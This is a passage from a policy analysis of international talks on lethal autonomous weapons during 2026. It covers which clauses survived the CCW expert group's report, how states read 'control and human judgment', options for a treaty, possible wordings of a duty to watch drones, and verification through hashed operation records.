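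The weapon should operate under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses what the law requires and has due regard for ethics. The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of autonomous engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Someone should be able to deactivate it in good time "and/or" it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it automatically. It should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

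None of these measures requires anyone to watch the weapon. The commander on the road might have to add a cap on strikes and a timer that disables the drones, and could then close the screen. Because of the "and/or", the drones would not need a radio link. The draft explains control mainly through limits, and a commander can set all of those before launch. A strict reader could still object that a commander cannot control a weapon's effects without finding out what they are.

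Another, stricter clause prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. A timer would not have satisfied this clause if the commander had sent the drones into a town whose traffic nobody had studied. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC singled out the clause as a prohibition that states had to keep.

### What the final report kept and lost

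The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a June version of the rolling text, a July draft report and another draft that the chair circulated on 3 September, with a day and a half left. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date of adoption is 4 September. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

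The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by the human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for, so it includes a drone made to destroy radars if the drone can also kill their crews. The definition excludes a weapon that attacks a particular formation its users have picked out, but includes one that chooses among a class of targets, as the drones on the road do. The American directive makes much the same distinction.

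Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, finds the new wording looser than that of earlier drafts. Those drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The new wording requires only that components operate together, so it could cover a changing network in which one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and any of several drones strikes. States might then have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon. A network also makes it harder to detect that people have stopped supervising, because those at each node may assume that someone at another is watching.

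The rest of the text became narrower. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the June version with the adopted report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also lists changes. The table combines the changes from both sources.

| Subject | Drafts of 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
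| Ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Included | Kept |
| Responsibility and accountability of people | Included | Kept |
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Deleted |
| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Included | Deleted |
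| Human approval for material changes to targets or mission | Included | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Included | Deleted |
| Duty not to make, acquire or transfer unlawful weapons | Included | Deleted |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Included | Deleted |
| Design and development; ethical considerations | Included | Deleted |

The limits on target type, duration and area, and the measure on deactivation, are on neither list of deletions, which suggests that they survived in some form. What happened to the clause on mission parameters is less clear than the table implies. Türkiye still referred to such a clause on the last evening, so negotiators either cut it in the final hours or replaced it with something weaker than human approval.

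The chair deleted the whole clause on manufacture and transfer and left it for possible later negotiations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). While presenting the draft of 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked turning an existing duty into advice. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion but accepted it.

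Governments argued most openly about prediction. Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham responded with definitions, describing traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Pakistan's argument was stronger, since armies already state how often a shell may miss without being able to say which one will. The chair's later summary shows that the report still requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. That requirement may cover some of what the four deleted terms did, but it does not oblige anyone to keep a record.

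Israel also opposed the ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. It argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause already required states to follow the law. Austria was baffled, since the clause had long been in the text without objection and, in its view, restated existing law. Israel was right that commanders need not foresee everything, but the clause required them to anticipate effects only as far as IHL does. If the clause was redundant, as the United States thought, keeping it would have done no harm.

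The loss of the phrase "design and development" may matter most for a military that stops supervising its autonomous operations, because a text limited to use does not cover a ministry that orders drones without antennas. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, similarly find that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that build autonomous weapons. They call for continuous legal review of systems that are materially modified.

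### "Control and human judgment"

Delegations argued over the change in word order. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether attackers have taken feasible precautions. It described human control as the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. The word "human" applies to both terms in "human judgement and control", but may apply only to judgment in "control and human judgment". Portugal and Pakistan feared that the latter wording could allow a machine to exercise control by itself.

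On that reading, a boundary programmed into the drones' software counts as control, and the commander's decision to launch counts as human judgement. The commander on the road has both and may close the screen. A commander who sends drones to search a district for three days, with no cap on the number of strikes, may also close it. If either attack is unlawful, it is because it breaches duties that existed before the report, such as the duties to take precautions in attack and to take constant care.

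A lawyer defending such a patrol might go further and make a weak argument that nobody could have made before September: that states considered and rejected both a cap on strikes and a ban on unpredictable effects. The argument is weak because leaving a rule out of a report does not repeal it, and because several governments accepted the text only as a minimum.

### Three governments on what they agreed

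Türkiye put its reading on record a few hours before the adoption. It stated that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", and that nobody should read them as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye takes the word "must" in the text to reflect only duties that each state already has. It also does not want the group's work ever to become the basis for a binding instrument. The chair invited replies, but no delegation asked to speak.

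One government's statement does not determine what a text means for the others. Türkiye was also rejecting a requirement the text did not contain, since even the December draft allowed weapons to operate without constant direct control. But the statement will make it harder to argue later that the phrase implied a duty to watch, because Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it did not.

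A week later, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia repeated that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control, and it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. A state can hardly breach a duty if it may decide what the duty requires. If the Ukrainian reconstruction of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, Russia could say that programming the flight to the petrol station was its chosen form of control.

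At the same meeting Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes "at last minute" and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Under the consensus rule, this tactic is effective because a delegation that wants a clause removed can threaten to block the whole report on the last night of a three-year mandate, and the others must then give up the clause or risk losing everything else. Austria concluded that another round of discussion would solve nothing and that the parties should now negotiate a protocol.

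### The Review Conference of November 2026

The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later there were 76, including 70 parties to the Convention. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the parties, enough to win a vote but short of consensus.

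*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans on offer in October. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. The 30 days in his plan would have equalled the formal meeting time the experts had needed just to agree on the elements.

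On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Such a resolution is a non-binding recommendation, and voting for it does not commit a government to a treaty. The full Assembly had already adopted a similar resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General had asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

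Halfway through the conference, the number of states backing a treaty reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November the ICRC warned governments that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Its *Advocacy paper* had already urged them to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

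Opponents of a binding text had not changed their position. The United States and Russia were among the states that rejected new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March. European governments wanted more, to varying degrees. Austria demanded a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September, before the final cuts, the minimum basis for moving forward. France had been willing to accept that draft and refine it later. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus.

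The conference ran over into the early hours of 21 November and agreed that the experts would keep drafting an instrument until 2028. According to 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, the parties could not agree to start negotiating a protocol and left the expert group to recommend whether the text should have legal force. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, regards the result as minimal.

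The outcome now requires the group to write an instrument and recommend what status it should have, which is more than a promise to keep talking. But the recommendation needs consensus, so the governments that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028.

### A protocol, a separate treaty or a non-binding text

A CCW protocol would have the advantage of involving the states that make and use most of these weapons. It would enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it, and it would bind only the states that accept it. Because the CCW works by consensus, reluctant governments can weaken the text and then still decline to join. Negotiations under this rule produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, when few armies wanted such weapons, but failed in 2011 on cluster munitions, which several large armies regarded as useful.

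By then other states had adopted the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW, much as they had done earlier with a treaty on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Willing states could write a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by a majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote within days.

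A separate treaty could set out an exact duty to watch or recall autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the armies whose drones are now selecting targets over Ukraine. It could still affect them indirectly, for example if its parties refused to export components or to take part in joint operations that use unwatched weapons. The treaty might also give governments that stay outside it an excuse to stop discussing the subject in Geneva.

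A non-binding text is the quickest option and the one most likely to include the United States, which in 2022 endorsed a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns. A state that ignored such a text would breach no obligation and owe no reparation. But militaries might copy its standards into their manuals, and a court could use those manuals to decide what precautions were feasible.

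The contents matter more than the choice among the three. A binding protocol that required only "control and human judgment", as Türkiye and Russia understand it, would add little to what armies must already do. A voluntary code with a fixed rule on how often someone must check a patrol could change more, at least in armies that take such codes seriously. A strong protocol would be better than either, but the events of September give little reason to expect one by 2028 unless the United States or Russia changes its position.

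### A duty of control compared with limits on targets

The ICRC also wants a future treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to allow all others to target only objects that are military by nature. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, Human Rights Watch likewise asks for a ban on systems that target people, but would leave that ban to the negotiations.

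Such rules are easier to apply than a duty of control. A petrol station is not military by nature, so the ICRC's limit would make the attack in Zaporizhzhia unlawful regardless of who was watching or how the operator had programmed the drone. Under a control clause, lawyers would first have to agree on what control means. A commander can also follow a limit on targets more easily at launch, because it depends less on predicting the next few hours.

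They would also ban some attacks that are lawful today and not reckless. Suppose enemy soldiers are dug in along a ridge that no civilian has visited for months. An army may shell them with artillery, but it could not send a drone to select and attack them, even if the drone was less likely than a shell to hit anyone else. The ICRC answers that no drone can reliably recognise a soldier who has surrendered or lost consciousness. This is unlikely to persuade armies short of infantry, and Ukraine's reported tests against Russian soldiers suggest that some of them want such weapons.

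Limits on targets cannot deal with surrenders and ceasefires, because a tank remains military by nature even when its crew wants to give up or the war has ended. A treaty would therefore also need rules ensuring that someone can find out when to stop the weapons. If negotiators could obtain only one kind of rule, limits on targets would probably protect more civilians, because they would keep the weapons away from the buses, lorries and petrol stations where mistakes are most likely.

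### Three ways to word a duty to watch

None of the drafts contains an express duty to observe. Negotiators who wanted one would have to choose how strict to make it. A strict version might read, "A human shall observe each weapon continuously from activation to deactivation, and shall be able to stop it." A flexible one might read, "A human shall observe the weapon as far as feasible." A third could require renewal: "The weapon shall stop engaging targets unless a human has checked the conditions of its use and renewed its authorisation within a set interval."

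The patrol described earlier spends three days searching a border district for rocket launchers, with four drones always in the air. Civilians come near any given launcher once every ten hours on average. On the second night the enemy jams the radio link for six hours. On the third morning a market opens beside one of the launchers, and that evening the two governments agree to a ceasefire.

| Event | Continuous observation | Observation where feasible | Renewed authorisation |
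|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hours | 288 hours of watching, with one person per drone | As much as staffing allows | About 140 checks, one every 31 minutes |
| Six hours of jamming | Drones must stop at once | Drones may continue | Drones stop within 31 minutes |
| Market opens | Operator should see it and stop the drones | Someone may notice, if anyone is watching | A check every 90 seconds, or no attacks on that launcher |
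| Ceasefire | Operator recalls the drones | Operator recalls them if the link works | Authorisation lapses, even without a link |
| Proof of a breach | A gap in the watch | Evidence that watching was feasible | A strike without a valid renewal |

The intervals keep the chance that civilians have arrived unnoticed near a given launcher at about 5 per cent. They come from the formula in the earlier launcher example, with an assumed rate of two arrivals an hour once the market opens.

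A duty of continuous observation has two defects, although it looks like the safest option. First, it would outlaw weapons that armies have used openly for decades, including the Harpy in its fully autonomous mode, so the states that own them would not accept it. Second, it would require operators to watch but could not ensure that they notice what matters. The army would need 288 hours of attention from people whose performance, judging by Mackworth's experiments, starts to decline within half an hour. An exhausted operator who stared at the screen and missed the market would still have complied.

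A duty of feasible observation would be the easiest to negotiate, because governments already accept the word "feasible" in the rules on precautions. But the duty lapses during the jamming, while the danger is growing. After six hours there is a 45 per cent chance that civilians have come near a given launcher, and the drones are still allowed to continue unless the general rules on attacks forbid it. A prosecutor or a claimant state would also have to prove that the commander could have spared someone to watch, using staffing records that only the commander's side has.

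The renewal rule fits the patrol best because it requires attention when a new decision is due. It resembles the 1907 rule on drifting mines. The authorisation expires unless someone acts, so the drones stop if someone forgets to renew it, the radio breaks or the commander dies. An operator could renew it through a receiver that gives off no signal, while a reconnaissance aircraft or an observer on a hill supplied the information.

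This rule has its own weaknesses. An enemy could suspend the patrol by jamming it, so the army would lose some of the advantage it bought autonomous drones for. Commanders could also defeat the rule by setting an interval of three days between renewals. The treaty would have to require an interval no longer than the conditions can reasonably be expected to last, and make the commander record the reasons for it before launch. Negotiators might add a maximum for places where civilians live. A busy officer could still renew every authorisation without checking anything, as reviewers allegedly approved names on the Lavender lists, but the treaty could at least require a record of the information the officer had in front of them.

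### Verification

Inspectors can count missiles and seal a chemical plant, but they can't tell by looking at a drone from the outside whether anyone is monitoring it. Two aircraft that look identical may run different software, and an army can update that software after the inspectors leave. The existing CCW protocols also don't provide for inspectors. Under the protocol on landmines, for example, states report on their own compliance and discuss it at conferences.

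Inspectors can check compliance with some parts of a control rule by examining the drone. They can look for a receiver for recall orders and a timer that disables the drone. After an attack, investigators can examine the wreckage instead, as Ukrainian specialists did when they found no antennas on the Russian drones. It is much harder to prove from wreckage that the operator studied the area before launch or renewed an authorisation during the flight.

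Records could fill part of this gap without revealing military secrets. Before each operation, the army could store its orders, target profile, limits and reasons in a file and send an international body only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that would be different if the file were changed. It could do the same each time it renewed the operation. If someone later accused the army of an unlawful strike, it could show the file to investigators, who would compute its hash and compare it with the one sent earlier to check that the file had not been altered. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a similar scheme in 2013.

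The inspectors could expose a habit of not watching by checking a modest number of files, though they would probably miss a single lapse. Suppose an army fails to renew an authorisation in 5 per cent of its operations. If inspectors choose 60 operations at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one failure. If only 1 per cent of operations have failures, the chance falls to about 45 per cent.

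A hash can prove that a file has not changed since the army sent it, but not that its contents were true. An army could also run some operations without recording them. Investigators would therefore have to compare the records with evidence the army does not control, such as satellite pictures, hospital admissions and drone fragments. A strike with no matching file would then be a breach in itself, which is easier to establish than what a commander knew. The GGE dropped the reference to traceability from its report, so the report would not require any of this. Supporters of verification will have to win that argument again in the talks that run to 2028.
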